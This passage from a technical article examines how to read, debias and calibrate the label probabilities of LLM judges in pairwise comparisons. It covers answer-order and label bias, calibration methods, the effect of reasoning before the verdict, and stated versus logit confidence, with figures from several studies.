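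Suppose a judge prefers answer A with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.60 in the two orders for one pair, and 0.99 and 0.45 for another. Counting the share of orders in which A wins gives the first pair a score of 1 and the second 0.5. BPE averages the probabilities, which gives 0.575 and 0.72, so the second pair now shows the stronger preference for A.

Running both orders also improved accuracy over a single order in all 12 combinations, by 0.1 to 5.0 percentage points, but required a second pass. It doesn't always help; on JudgeBench, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.2%.

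BPE can't distinguish a judge that is steady but close to undecided from one that contradicts itself. A judge that gives R 0.55 in both orders gets the same score as one that gives 0.92 in one order and 0.18 in the other, because both average 0.55. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that their score penalises position bias only through the average and doesn't measure it. Storing $b$ for each pair alongside $\bar{p}$ distinguishes the two cases and requires no extra judge calls.

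### Why contradictory verdicts still carry signal

An evaluator who collects only letters usually calls a pair a tie when the two orders contradict each other, which discards information. In the running example, the judge picks the first slot both times, with log-odds of 2.5 when R is there and 1.5 when S is. Its lean toward the first slot decides both letters, but the difference in log-odds shows that it prefers R.

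In their work on judgment distributions, Wang and colleagues compared two ways to combine a judge's results from both answer orders. The judge could choose the first response, the second or a tie. One method took the most likely verdict from each order and then combined the two verdicts. The other combined the two probability distributions first and took the most likely verdict from the result. With Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, combining the distributions first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% when the judge reasoned before its verdict, and from 52.4% to 66.1% when it did not.

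The two methods can differ only on pairs where the two orders gave different verdicts, so the entire 16.4-point gain comes from those pairs. The first method counts a contradiction as a tie, which scores half a point. If nearly all of those pairs were outright contradictions, the combined distributions must have picked the right response on at least about two thirds of them.

GPT-4o improved only slightly, from 88.1% to 88.4%, since it gave contradictory verdicts much less often. However, the mean squared error of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts rose from 0.240 to 0.265, because a wrong winner is further from the truth than a tie. Using the mean of the combined distribution, instead of reducing it to a verdict, gave an accuracy of 73.2% and an error of 0.222.

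A preference can be recovered only if the judge still responds to the content of the answers. On one dataset, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response in more than 99% of judgments on swapped pairs, so the chosen letters alone give almost no information about quality. The log-odds might give more, but they may not for the judges described earlier, which consistently favor the first position when they aren't about to write a label.

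### Separating slot from label

If the evaluator swaps two responses but still labels the first slot A, each response changes both slot and label. The measured $b$ is therefore the sum of the judge's slot preference and its label preference. To separate them, the evaluator has to vary slot and label independently.

In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman found that Llama 2 7B was biased toward the letter B when classifying film reviews. With the options "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive", it classified 100% of the positive reviews correctly but only 15% of the negative ones. When they swapped the two meanings, the model preferred "(B) Negative". It still preferred B when they moved that option to the top of the list, which ruled out a preference for the last option.

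Relabelling the options as P and N brought accuracy to 75% on positive reviews and 96% on negative ones. This fix suits categories with natural initials, but it can't be applied to two chatbot responses, which have none.

A full test crosses the two orders with the two label assignments, which makes four prompts per pair of answers. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) ran this test on GPT-6 Luna in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*. The model played a student choosing between two tutors' answers, with reasoning turned off. Across five sets of simulated students, its log-odds favoured the answer shown first by 0.24 to 0.48 and the answer labelled A by 0.13 to 0.23.

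The table applies the leans from their development set, 0.38 for the slot and 0.22 for the label, to two equally good answers.

| Place of R | Label of R | Log-odds for R | Probability of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0.38 + 0.22 = 0.60 | 0.65 |
| First | B | 0.38 − 0.22 = 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Second | A | −0.38 + 0.22 = −0.16 | 0.46 |
| Second | B | −0.38 − 0.22 = −0.60 | 0.35 |

An ordinary swap uses only the top and bottom rows. Their log-odds average to zero, so two prompts are enough to remove both leans if the leans are constant. The other two rows are needed to tell which lean is responsible, and they can also reveal leans that cancel each other out. For example, a judge that favours the first slot by 1 and the label B by 1 looks unbiased in an ordinary swap.

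These leans come from sampled choices, not label logits. Puech and colleagues drew four single-letter answers per prompt and converted the counts into smoothed log-odds, which can't go beyond about 2.2 in either direction. All four answers agreed on 73% to 79% of prompts, so most readings were at that limit. The leans in the model's logits may well be larger, because this method can't record shifts past the limit.

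### Estimating the lean once and removing it

Running both orders doubles the cost. An older approach estimates the judge's preference for each label once, then removes it from every later reading.

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced contextual calibration for GPT-3. The evaluator replaces the input with a content-free one, such as "N/A", and reads the label probabilities. Any preference must then come from the prompt and the labels, so the evaluator divides it out of the real readings. For a two-label judge, this means subtracting the log-odds measured on the content-free input. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.80 when both responses are "N/A", the estimated bias toward A is 1.39 in log-odds. Subtracting this from the running example's log-odds of 2.5 leaves 1.11, a probability of 0.75. The method raised GPT-3's average accuracy and made it vary less between prompts, although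 the choice of content-free input affected the results.

Contextual calibration's weak point is its assumption that "N/A" has no content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the sentence and the question, the model leaned toward saying yes, apparently because the two texts matched. The same problem appeared in other tasks that compare several texts. A pairwise judge also compares texts, and two identical non-answers are an odd input for it, so contextual calibration looks like a poor choice here.

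PriDe, from *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), uses real questions instead. It assumes that the observed probability of a label is proportional to a prior for that label times the model's belief in the content attached to it:

$$P(\text{label}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{label}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{response with that label})$$

The evaluator takes a small sample of questions, rotates the options through the labels, and averages each label's log-probability over the rotations. Because every option appears under every label, the effect of the options' content cancels, leaving the model's prior preference for each label. For all other questions, the evaluator runs a single prompt, divides each label's probability by that label's average prior, and rescales the results to sum to one.

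With two labels, PriDe reduces to the additive model with the same $b$ for every pair. Averaging $z_A - z_B$ over the two orders gives $b$, and dividing the label probabilities by the prior subtracts $b$ from $z_A - z_B$. The prior includes both slot bias and label bias, so this removes them together without showing how much each contributes.

Running one order and subtracting $b$ is reliable only if $b$ is nearly constant across pairs. Suppose the sample gives $b = 2$, but its true value for one pair is 1. With $d = 0.5$ and R first, the judge's log-odds are 1.5. Subtracting 2 leaves −0.5, a probability of 0.38, so the corrected result favors the wrong answer. Running both orders of that pair would have given 0.62.

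Researchers still use label priors, partly as a diagnostic. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) estimates them with PriDe from 5% of the questions in each test. A simpler estimate, each letter's average probability over questions and rotations, gave much the same order when the tests were ranked by how uneven the prior was. Another successor, CalibraEval, does not divide by the prior. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes it as learning a function that maps the observed probabilities to corrected ones.

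An evaluator who compares three or more systems can also estimate the judge's lean without showing any pair twice. Suppose the average log-odds are 2.5 for system X over Y with X first, 2.3 for Y over Z with Y first, and 1.2 for Z over X with Z first. The quality differences cancel when the three are added, so the total of 6.0 equals $3b$, and $b$ is 2. Cai and colleagues proved a general version of this and tested it on data in which they swapped only 5% of the comparisons. Rankings that ignored order got markedly worse at predicting human preferences, while those that modelled it stayed stable. The calculation assumes that each system has a single quality score and that the judge's lean is the same in every comparison.

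An estimate of position bias applies only to the judge it came from, whichever method produced it. *BayesJudge* (2026) fitted position coefficients of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same summaries, where negative values indicate a preference for the second slot. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons. It chose the second slot in both orders in 794 of them and the first slot in both orders in one.

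### What averaging leaves behind

Any two log-odds fit the additive model perfectly, because the model has two unknowns for every pair. A judge that gives 2.5 in one order and −1.5 in the other may have a true preference of 0.5 and a lean of 2. Or it may detect an error in S only when S comes second, so that only one of the readings takes the error into account. The average is 0.5 in both cases. Averaging removes a constant lean, but if the order changes how the judge evaluates a particular pair, averaging only mixes the two readings.

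*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had Jev, a model that returns probabilities, compare pairs of statements in two political science studies. Swapping the order of the statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in the other. On average, Jev leaned slightly toward the statement shown second in the first study (about 0.036 in probability), but barely leaned at all in the second (0.003). So the verdicts in the second study flipped even though there was hardly any constant lean to subtract. Random variation explains little of this, since repeating identical requests changed the winner only 1.4% of the time.

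Puech and colleagues' data also suggest that the effect of answer order varies between pairs. A constant lean would shift all the log-odds equally and leave the correlation between the two orders close to 1, but the correlation was 0.65 to 0.72. Between the two label assignments it was 0.89 to 0.90, so changing the letters mostly shifted the log-odds by a similar amount across pairs, while changing the order altered which pairs had strong preferences. Sampling noise was too small to account for the gap. All four prompts favoured the same answer on only 54% to 55% of pairs.

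These disagreements partly cancel over many comparisons. Puech and colleagues estimated the reliability of the four-prompt average by fitting scores to each order separately. The reliability was 0.94 to 0.96 for a student's average preferences over a session of 24 questions, and 0.82 to 0.87 for how a single question departed from that average. The disagreements cancel less in a verdict on a single pair, so a large gap between the pair's two log-odds is a good reason to have a person review it.

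## What happens when the judge reasons before its verdict

So far, the judge has mostly given its verdict immediately. Many evaluators instead ask it to write out its reasoning first, and reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, do this by default. The evaluator then has to read the label logits after the reasoning, where the verdict appears. By then, the logits usually give one label a probability close to 1, even for pairs that are difficult for the judge.

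Lee and colleagues did this in two steps. They asked PaLM 2 to explain which of two summaries was better and let it write up to 512 tokens. They then added the explanation and the words "Preferred Summary=" to the original prompt to make a second prompt, and read the preference probability at the next token as usual.

### Why the probabilities move towards 0 and 1

Suppose a judge compares the two bread answers from the first section and ends its reasoning with "Response B also mentions the gluten, so it is slightly better." The model can now predict the label from that sentence, with hardly any further judgement about bread. If B's logit is 8 higher than A's, B's preference probability is 0.9997. That number measures how predictable the label is after the sentence, and doesn't reflect that the judge found B only slightly better.

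*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) demonstrates the effect in models that answer questions about images. On 200 illustrated maths problems from MathVista, a model answered, then repeatedly reasoned further and answered again, with all the earlier text still in view. The first answers had log-probabilities clearly below zero, but after one more round the log-probabilities were close to zero, which means a probability close to 1. Leaving the earlier answer in view exaggerates the effect, and the paper calls this its most extreme form. On another dataset, answers, including wrong ones, tended to have higher probabilities when the reasoning mentioned them more often. Neither dataset involved judging, but a judge that reasons first also gives its verdict after its reasoning.

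### One reasoning text out of many

A judge could write many different explanations for the same pair, and some may favour A while others favour B. Let $x$ be the prompt and $r$ a complete reasoning text. If the judge always ends with one of the two labels, its overall preference probability is an average over all the texts it could write:

$$p_A(x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, p_A(x, r)$$

Here $P(r \mid x)$ is the probability that the judge writes text $r$, and $p_A(x, r)$ is the preference probability read after that text. The sum covers far too many possible texts to compute. An evaluator who reads the logits after one text gets only one value of $p_A(x, r)$.

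Suppose 60% of a judge's reasoning texts favour A and lead to a preference probability of 0.999 for A, while the other 40% favour B and lead to a probability of 0.001 for A. The average is 0.60, but no single text gives a value near that. Greedy decoding doesn't help, because it produces the same text, and therefore the same extreme value, every time. That value may also reflect the minority verdict, since choosing the most probable token at each step need not lead to the most common conclusion.

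The variance of the verdict shows where the uncertainty has gone. Writing $p$ for the overall probability and $p_r$ for the probability after text $r$,

$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}_r\bigl[p_r(1-p_r)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}_r(p_r)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the text is written, and the second is the disagreement between texts. In the example they are 0.001 and 0.239, so more than 99% of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between texts, which the label logits after a single text can't show.

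This also weakens the methods from the previous section. If a reasoning judge is nearly certain in both answer orders, the mean of its two probabilities is close to 0, 0.5 or 1, so Bidirectional Preference Entropy adds little to checking whether the two verdicts agree. Subtracting an estimated lean also changes the probability little. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) calls contextual calibration and Batch Calibration inapplicable to reasoning judges because both methods work on the logits of a single output token. An evaluator could still apply them at the verdict token, but subtracting a lean of 2 from log-odds of 8 leaves 6, a probability of 0.998. If answer order affects which conclusion the reasoning reaches, most of the bias is already in the text before the verdict token.

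### Narrower distributions, mixed effects on accuracy

Wang and colleagues measured the narrowing of the judgment distribution when a judge reasons first. They tested GPT-4o and three smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, on RewardBench and MT-Bench, with and without reasoning. Reasoning often lowered accuracy when the judges scored responses. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the sharper distribution, which leaves little spread to average over.

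Other studies have found that reasoning improves verdicts, by varying amounts. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, it raised PaLM 2's agreement with human preferences by 1.2 to 1.4 points with a short prompt and by at most 0.6 with a detailed one. The gain was much larger in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), which compared Qwen 3 models with their thinking mode on and off. On M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, the average score was 84.45 with thinking and 75.57 without. The thinking judges were also more consistent when the researchers introduced biases. Some of the difference is probably because Qwen 3's developers trained it to reason, unlike the older models that Wang and colleagues prompted to do so. Turning reasoning off to get a more graded probability can therefore make a current model considerably less accurate.

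### Reading the verdict inside a JSON reply

Xu's first attempt to read verdict probabilities failed because the alternatives to the single letter were punctuation rather than the other verdicts. Xu fixed this in the second attempt by returning to the original prompt, which requests a JSON reply, and finding the token that begins the verdict in that reply. The alternatives at that position are the other verdict words.

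The judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave 279 readable replies. The chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In 57 of the replies, the judge answered "supports" or "refutes" when the reference verdict was "conflicting". "Conflicting" was not among the 20 most probable tokens in any of those 57. Across all 279 replies, "conflicting" was the second most probable verdict only once.

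Xu's explanation is that the required JSON puts a reasoning field before the verdict field, so the judge makes its decision in the reasoning and then copies it into the verdict field. This may also explain some of the near-certain probabilities that *VERDI* reports for structured JSON output, although a JSON reply doesn't have to contain reasoning.

A judge's reasoning can include evidence on both sides of a claim even when the judge assigns "conflicting" a low probability. In a separate test, Xu had the judges list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. On claims where the reference verdict was "conflicting", gpt-oss-120b chose a single direction 58 times, and in 27 of those cases it had listed evidence pointing the other way.

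The checks from earlier sections would not catch the problem, because Xu read the right token and the label mass was almost exactly 1. An evaluator also has to look at what comes before the verdict. If the verdict field came first, the reading would be taken before the written explanation, though a reasoning model may still have thought about the pair before starting the JSON. Moving the field also changes the judge, because the explanation can no longer influence the verdict.

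Radharapu and colleagues' results suggest that token probabilities are often uninformative in judges that reason first. On JudgeBench, the maximum token probability had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.64 for seven such judges, and below 0.52 for five of them. They don't specify whether this is the probability of the verdict token or a summary of the whole reply, so the results are only indirect evidence about label logits.

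### Clamping the labels in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers used a feedback model's label probabilities as training targets. They report that the model usually stated outright in its reasoning which option was better, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. Models trained on these targets learned to give more extreme responses.

To solve this, the researchers clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. A range of 20% to 80% slightly improved the results. A range of 40% to 60% worked better, and they used it for the main experiments. They judged these improvements by the quality and variety of the trained models' responses, but they give no measurements for the different ranges.

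Clamping reduces the difference that the preference model learns to put between the two responses' scores. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a target of $t$ pulls this difference towards $\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$, which is 6.9 for a target of 0.999, 1.39 for 0.8 and 0.41 for 0.6. The preference model still learns which response the feedback model chose.

Clamping can't recover how close the decision was. If the judge gives one pair 0.97 and another 0.9999 after reasoning, both become 0.6, so the clamped label is in effect a hard label with less weight. That can be enough for training, but clamped probabilities are a poor way to report an evaluation. A system that wins 70% of its comparisons with near certainty would have an average clamped probability of 0.54. *Constitutional AI* notes that real soft labels would have required sampling several reasoning texts for each label.

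### Averaging several reasoning texts

With $K$ sampled texts, the evaluator reads the preference probability after each one and takes the mean:

$$\hat p_A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_A(x, r_i)$$

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, used this method with models they had trained to check maths solutions. The model writes out its checks, then answers whether the solution is correct, and the score is the probability of "Yes" averaged over 32 texts. (They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities.) In one example, a solution rearranged the equation of a line incorrectly. One text found the mistake and concluded "No", but the average probability of "Yes" was 0.438. This is 14/32 to three decimal places, so probably 14 texts accepted the solution with near certainty and 18 rejected it. The text that found the mistake would not, on its own, have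 revealed this split.

If each reading is close to 0 or 1, averaging the probabilities is hardly more precise than counting the written verdicts, which can be done through any API. For an overall probability of 0.60, the standard error is then about 0.15 with 10 texts and 0.09 with 32. The probabilities are worth reading if some texts leave the judge undecided.

The formula averages probabilities. Averaging log-odds would let the most extreme reading dominate, as it would with two answer orders, and nearly every reading is extreme after the judge has reasoned.

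Averaging more texts doesn't necessarily improve the verdict. Lee and colleagues compared one greedy text with the average over 16 sampled texts on the summary task, running both answer orders each time:

| Reasoning texts per order | Sampling temperature | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

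Every average did worse than both the greedy text and the same prompt without reasoning, which reached 77.4%. Using 4 texts instead of 16 changed the results by at most 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling produced worse explanations than greedy decoding. That fits the results, since more samples give a better estimate of the judge's average verdict at a given temperature, and its verdicts may be worse at that temperature. The experiment measured only agreement, so the averaged probabilities could still have been better at showing which verdicts were doubtful.

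The other problem is the amount of compute required. Generating 16 texts in each of two orders takes 32 generations per pair, or 16,000 tokens at 500 tokens each. The direct method needs two passes and generates no tokens. Radharapu and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 samples for voting and found that 10 worked best, at a temperature of 0.7.

In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) find that single verdicts from thinking judges are noisy, and that common ways of combining them, including majority voting, become inconsistent when the judge can declare a tie. Their method uses the full distribution of votes, so it treats a narrow split differently from a strong consensus. Storing the number of votes for each verdict, rather than only the winner, lets an evaluator make this distinction later.

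### Skipping the reasoning or asking for a probability

Skipping the reasoning takes the least compute, but not every model allows it. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small judges with a limit of either 10 tokens, for a one-word verdict, or 8,192, for a reasoned one. Models that always reason used up all 10 tokens before they could write a verdict. Their first-token logits would be a poor measure of preference, since that token begins the reasoning. These models also need sampling to produce valid output, so each run produces just one randomly sampled piece of reasoning.

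Other models, such as Qwen 3, let the user turn thinking off. The evaluator can then read the label logits directly, but the probability describes the judge without reasoning. It does not apply to a verdict from the thinking mode, because the two modes can prefer different responses. It is more useful for deciding which pairs need reasoning. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a related approach, in which a judge gives a probability for every label without writing an explanation, and the system accepts confident verdicts and escalates uncertain ones. Escalating only the pairs near 0.5 to a reasoning judge would keep most of the compute savings, as long as the direct probabilities identify the difficult pairs.

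The remaining option is to ask the judge to state the probability that A is better than B. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a version that does this and reads the number from the reply. This adds only a few tokens. Unlike the label's probability, the stated number can reflect a phrase such as "slightly better" in the reasoning. Radharapu and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated when the prompt first had the judge discuss its uncertainty in hedged language.

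But a stated probability also depends on the reasoning text that precedes it. If the judge would have noticed an error in response A on another run, it can't account for that unless its current reasoning considers the possibility. An evaluator can check for this with little compute by running a sample of pairs several times. If the judge states 0.9 for A in one run and 0.9 for B in the next, neither number describes how reliable it is on that pair.

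## How well the probabilities match correct verdicts

Whether a preference probability of 0.9 for a response is too high depends on what it should match. That could be the chance that the verdict agrees with a reference label, the share of people who prefer that response, or how often the judge chooses it when its answer is sampled many times.

### Three possible targets

The restricted softmax matches the judge's own sampling rate by construction, at least when the judge answers without reasoning first and is sampled at temperature 1. The formula doesn't use reference labels or people's preferences, so any match between $p_A$ and either of them has to come from the model's training.

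The right probability can depend on whether a judge is predicting the reference label or the share of people who prefer a response. Suppose 60% of a large group of annotators prefer response R, 40% prefer S, and the reference label is the majority's choice. R is then the correct verdict, and a judge predicting the label should give R a probability of 1 if it is sure that most annotators prefer R, while a judge predicting the share should give R 0.60.

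Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, 60% of annotators prefer one response, and the reference label is that majority choice. A judge that always gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.60 matches the annotators' split, but its expected calibration error (ECE) against the reference labels is 0.40 because all 100 of its verdicts are correct. A judge that always gives that choice a probability of 1 has an ECE of 0, but it overstates the share of annotators who agree by 0.40 on every pair.

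The size of the conflict depends on how many people supply each label. If the label is one randomly drawn annotator's choice, R matches it 60% of the time, and 0.60 is right for both purposes. The majority of three annotators picks R about 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. The correct confidence for the same verdict therefore changes with the number of annotators per label, so a calibration result is hard to interpret without that number.

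Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, argue that a judge's probability should match the share of people who prefer an answer, because a majority label leaves out the minority's view and hides whether a question was contested or clear. This target makes sense for open-ended chat, but for a maths problem with a known answer, the probability that the verdict is correct is more useful.

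### Confidence against reference labels

Badshah and colleagues include results for the plain restricted softmax with each pair shown in one order. The table shows results for five judges on MT-Bench, then for one of those judges on four other benchmarks. Skywork-Critic is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained specifically to compare responses.

| Judge | Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
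|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 0.731 | 0.239 | 0.970 | 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MT-Bench | 0.752 | 0.234 | 0.986 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MT-Bench | 0.783 | 0.198 | 0.981 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MT-Bench | 0.755 | 0.185 | 0.940 | 0.741 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | MT-Bench | 0.771 | 0.161 | 0.932 | 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | RewardBench | 0.850 | 0.140 | 0.990 | 0.739 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chatbot Arena | 0.779 | 0.207 | 0.986 | 0.697 |
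| Qwen2.5-14B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.674 | 0.261 | 0.935 | 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | JudgeBench | 0.600 | 0.367 | 0.967 | 0.575 |

The fifth column estimates the judge's mean confidence, which the paper does not report. ECE averages the size of the gap in each bin, so it can't be smaller than the gap between overall mean confidence and overall accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\ge\; \overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \mathrm{acc}$$

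Mean confidence is therefore at most accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin. Assuming it does, Qwen2.5-7B had a mean confidence of 0.97 on MT-Bench, where 73% of its verdicts were correct, and Qwen2.5-14B had a mean confidence of about 0.97 on JudgeBench, where only 60% were correct. A confidence of 0.97 requires a gap of about 3.5 between the two label logits. The gap would be 1.0 if confidence matched the 73% accuracy, and 0.4 if it matched the 60% accuracy.

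A separate experiment in the same paper suggests the assumption is roughly true. Badshah and colleagues accepted every verdict with a confidence above 0.90, a threshold someone might choose to keep errors to at most 10%. On MT-Bench, 91% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts passed, and 25% of those were wrong. These figures and the overall error rate imply that about 44% of the verdicts below 0.90 were also wrong, so a verdict with a confidence of 0.85 from this judge was not much more likely to be right than wrong.

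Mean confidence also changed little between benchmarks. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy ranged from 60% to 85%, while its implied mean confidence stayed between 0.935 and 0.990. When a judge is nearly always close to certain, its ECE is close to its error rate. On JudgeBench, the ECE was 0.367 and the error rate was 0.400. Qwen2.5-32B had a lower ECE on MT-Bench than the 7B model, but its accuracy was 5 points higher and its implied confidence was no lower. Its lower ECE therefore reflects its higher accuracy and doesn't show that its confidence better distinguished correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

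Disagreement among annotators could in principle produce this pattern, since a judge that always picked the majority's choice would look overconfident against individual people's labels. But JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding questions with verifiable answers, and Qwen2.5-14B's ECE was highest there. Noisy labels can't explain that result. (Badshah and colleagues report using 2,000 pairs per benchmark, but JudgeBench has only 620, so this figure rests on fewer distinct pairs.)

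### Confidence against the share of people

Li and colleagues needed several votes per pair to measure how well the probabilities match people's preferences, but few datasets have them. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash vote ten times on each of 1,000 pairs, taking on a randomly chosen persona each time, so the probabilities are compared with the preferences of a simulated population.

The label softmax had a mean squared error of 0.116 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.178 for Qwen2.5-7B. The square roots of these give typical errors of 34 percentage points for Gemma and 42 for Qwen. Estimating a share from only ten votes adds at most 0.025 to the squared error, so most of the error came from the judges.

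In the older experiment by Chen and colleagues, 100 annotators labeled each sentence pair. A uniform guess over the three possible answers had a KL divergence of 0.364. Llama 3's softmax did better (0.231) and Mixtral's did worse (0.434), although Mixtral was slightly ahead of the uniform guess on two other distance measures. Showing the models four experts' labels and explanations lowered the divergence to about 0.21 at best for both. These results used a softmax temperature of 20, so the raw probabilities would have been far more extreme.

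The judge looks better in a more recent test by Puech and colleagues. Two of the paper's authors labelled 204 of the comparisons that GPT-6 Luna had judged in the role of a student. They saw the same student profile and answers as the judge, but not its verdict.

| Judge's probability for its favourite | Comparisons | Mean probability | Labellers chose the favourite | Labellers agreed with each other |
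|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 38 | 0.59 | 62% | 55% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 78 | 0.80 | 66% | 63% |
| 0.9 (the maximum) | 88 | 0.90 | 85% | 82% |

The average gap is 8 points, mostly because of the middle row. The last column suggests that the judge's uncertainty also reflects how much people disagree. If two people each chose the favourite with probability 0.9, they would agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), which matches the observed rate.

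However, these probabilities come from sampled choices, and the smoothing caps them at 0.9. Without the cap, a unanimous count would give a probability of 1, and the gap in the last row would be 15 points instead of 5. The study also had only two labellers, one of whom wrote the student profiles.

### Asking the judge for its confidence instead

Badshah and colleagues also asked each judge to rate its confidence from 0.0 (a total guess) to 1.0 (absolute certainty). They tested four general-purpose judges on three main benchmarks, which makes 12 combinations. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than the label probabilities in ten combinations, the same ECE in one and a higher ECE in one.

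But stated confidence was useless for finding errors. Across the 12 combinations, its AUROC was between 0.450 and 0.502, compared with 0.658 to 0.799 for the label probabilities. The label probabilities did much worse on JudgeBench, with AUROCs of 0.559 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.575 for the 14B model.

With Skywork-Critic, stated confidence had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on all three benchmarks, and its ECE was within 0.001 of the judge's accuracy minus 0.5. A constant confidence of 0.5 would produce those numbers. The judge may never have stated a confidence, and the software may have filled in 0.5, although the paper doesn't say so.

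*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* also found that stated probabilities were better calibrated than label probabilities. It used 490 pairs and a prompt that asked for the probability that A was better than B. The table sorts the pairs by that probability and shows how often A was better according to the reference scores.

| Probability of A | Label probability, mean | A better | Stated probability, mean | A better |
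|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

When the label probability of A averaged 0.98, A was the better response only 61% of the time. Confident verdicts for B averaged 0.97 and were right 69% of the time. The mean error over the five rows is 0.27 for label probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. This mean weights the rows equally, but most of the label probabilities fell in the top and bottom rows, where the errors were 0.37 and 0.29. Weighting the rows by size would therefore probably give an ECE higher than 0.27.

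The appendix with these results doesn't name the judge, but it was probably GPT-5, since the pairwise test the appendix belongs to used that model. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and if it reasoned before answering, that alone could have pushed the label probabilities towards 0 and 1.

The stated probabilities also seem to have separated good responses from bad ones better here. From the lowest row to the highest, the share of pairs where A was better rose from 12% to 76% for stated probabilities and from 31% to 61% for label probabilities. The paper reports no AUROC, but this looks like the opposite of what Badshah and colleagues found.

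The difference in prompts may explain the different results. Badshah and colleagues asked for a verdict and a rating of that verdict, so both kinds of confidence applied to the same choice. Asking for the probability that A is better calls for a new judgement, which can favour a different response from the one-letter answer. The judge asked for that probability was probably also much stronger than Badshah and colleagues' models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The chance-level AUROCs therefore show only that stated confidence failed to find errors with that prompt and those judges.

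The third comparison comes from content moderation. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six open models decide whether to flag about 1,400 texts from seven safety benchmarks, answering (A) to flag a text or (B) to leave it alone. Hu supplied the start of each answer, which fixed the position of the verdict token, a detail that was unclear in Badshah and colleagues' setup. Hu then applied a softmax to the two options' logits. The models also rated their own confidence from 1 to 10.

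Hu measured how well confidence scores rank correct verdicts above wrong ones, using the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). AURC is roughly the error rate among the most confident verdicts, averaged over every possible cut-off. Lower is better, and a confidence score that ranks verdicts at random has an AURC equal to the model's overall error rate.

| Model | Error rate | ECE, label | ECE, stated | AURC, label | AURC, stated |
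|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 |

For all six models, stated confidence had lower ECE, but label probabilities ranked errors better. The ranking advantage was sometimes small, as with Qwen2.5-7B, and stated confidence also ranked errors better than random for every model. Moderation is a different task from comparing two responses, but the calculation and overall pattern are the same.

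Hu also measured how often five sampled answers agreed, but for every model this ranked errors less well than label probabilities did. This is expected for confident models, because at a label probability of 0.97, five samples drawn at temperature 1 all agree 86% of the time, so most verdicts get the same top score.

For both of Li and colleagues' models, label probabilities were closer to the simulated vote shares than confidence stated without reasoning was, but they had a higher ECE. When the judge reasoned before stating its confidence, the stated confidence was better on both measures.

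### How a badly calibrated number can rank well

Label probabilities can be far too high and still rank verdicts well, because even small differences, such as between 0.95 and 0.999, can contain useful information.

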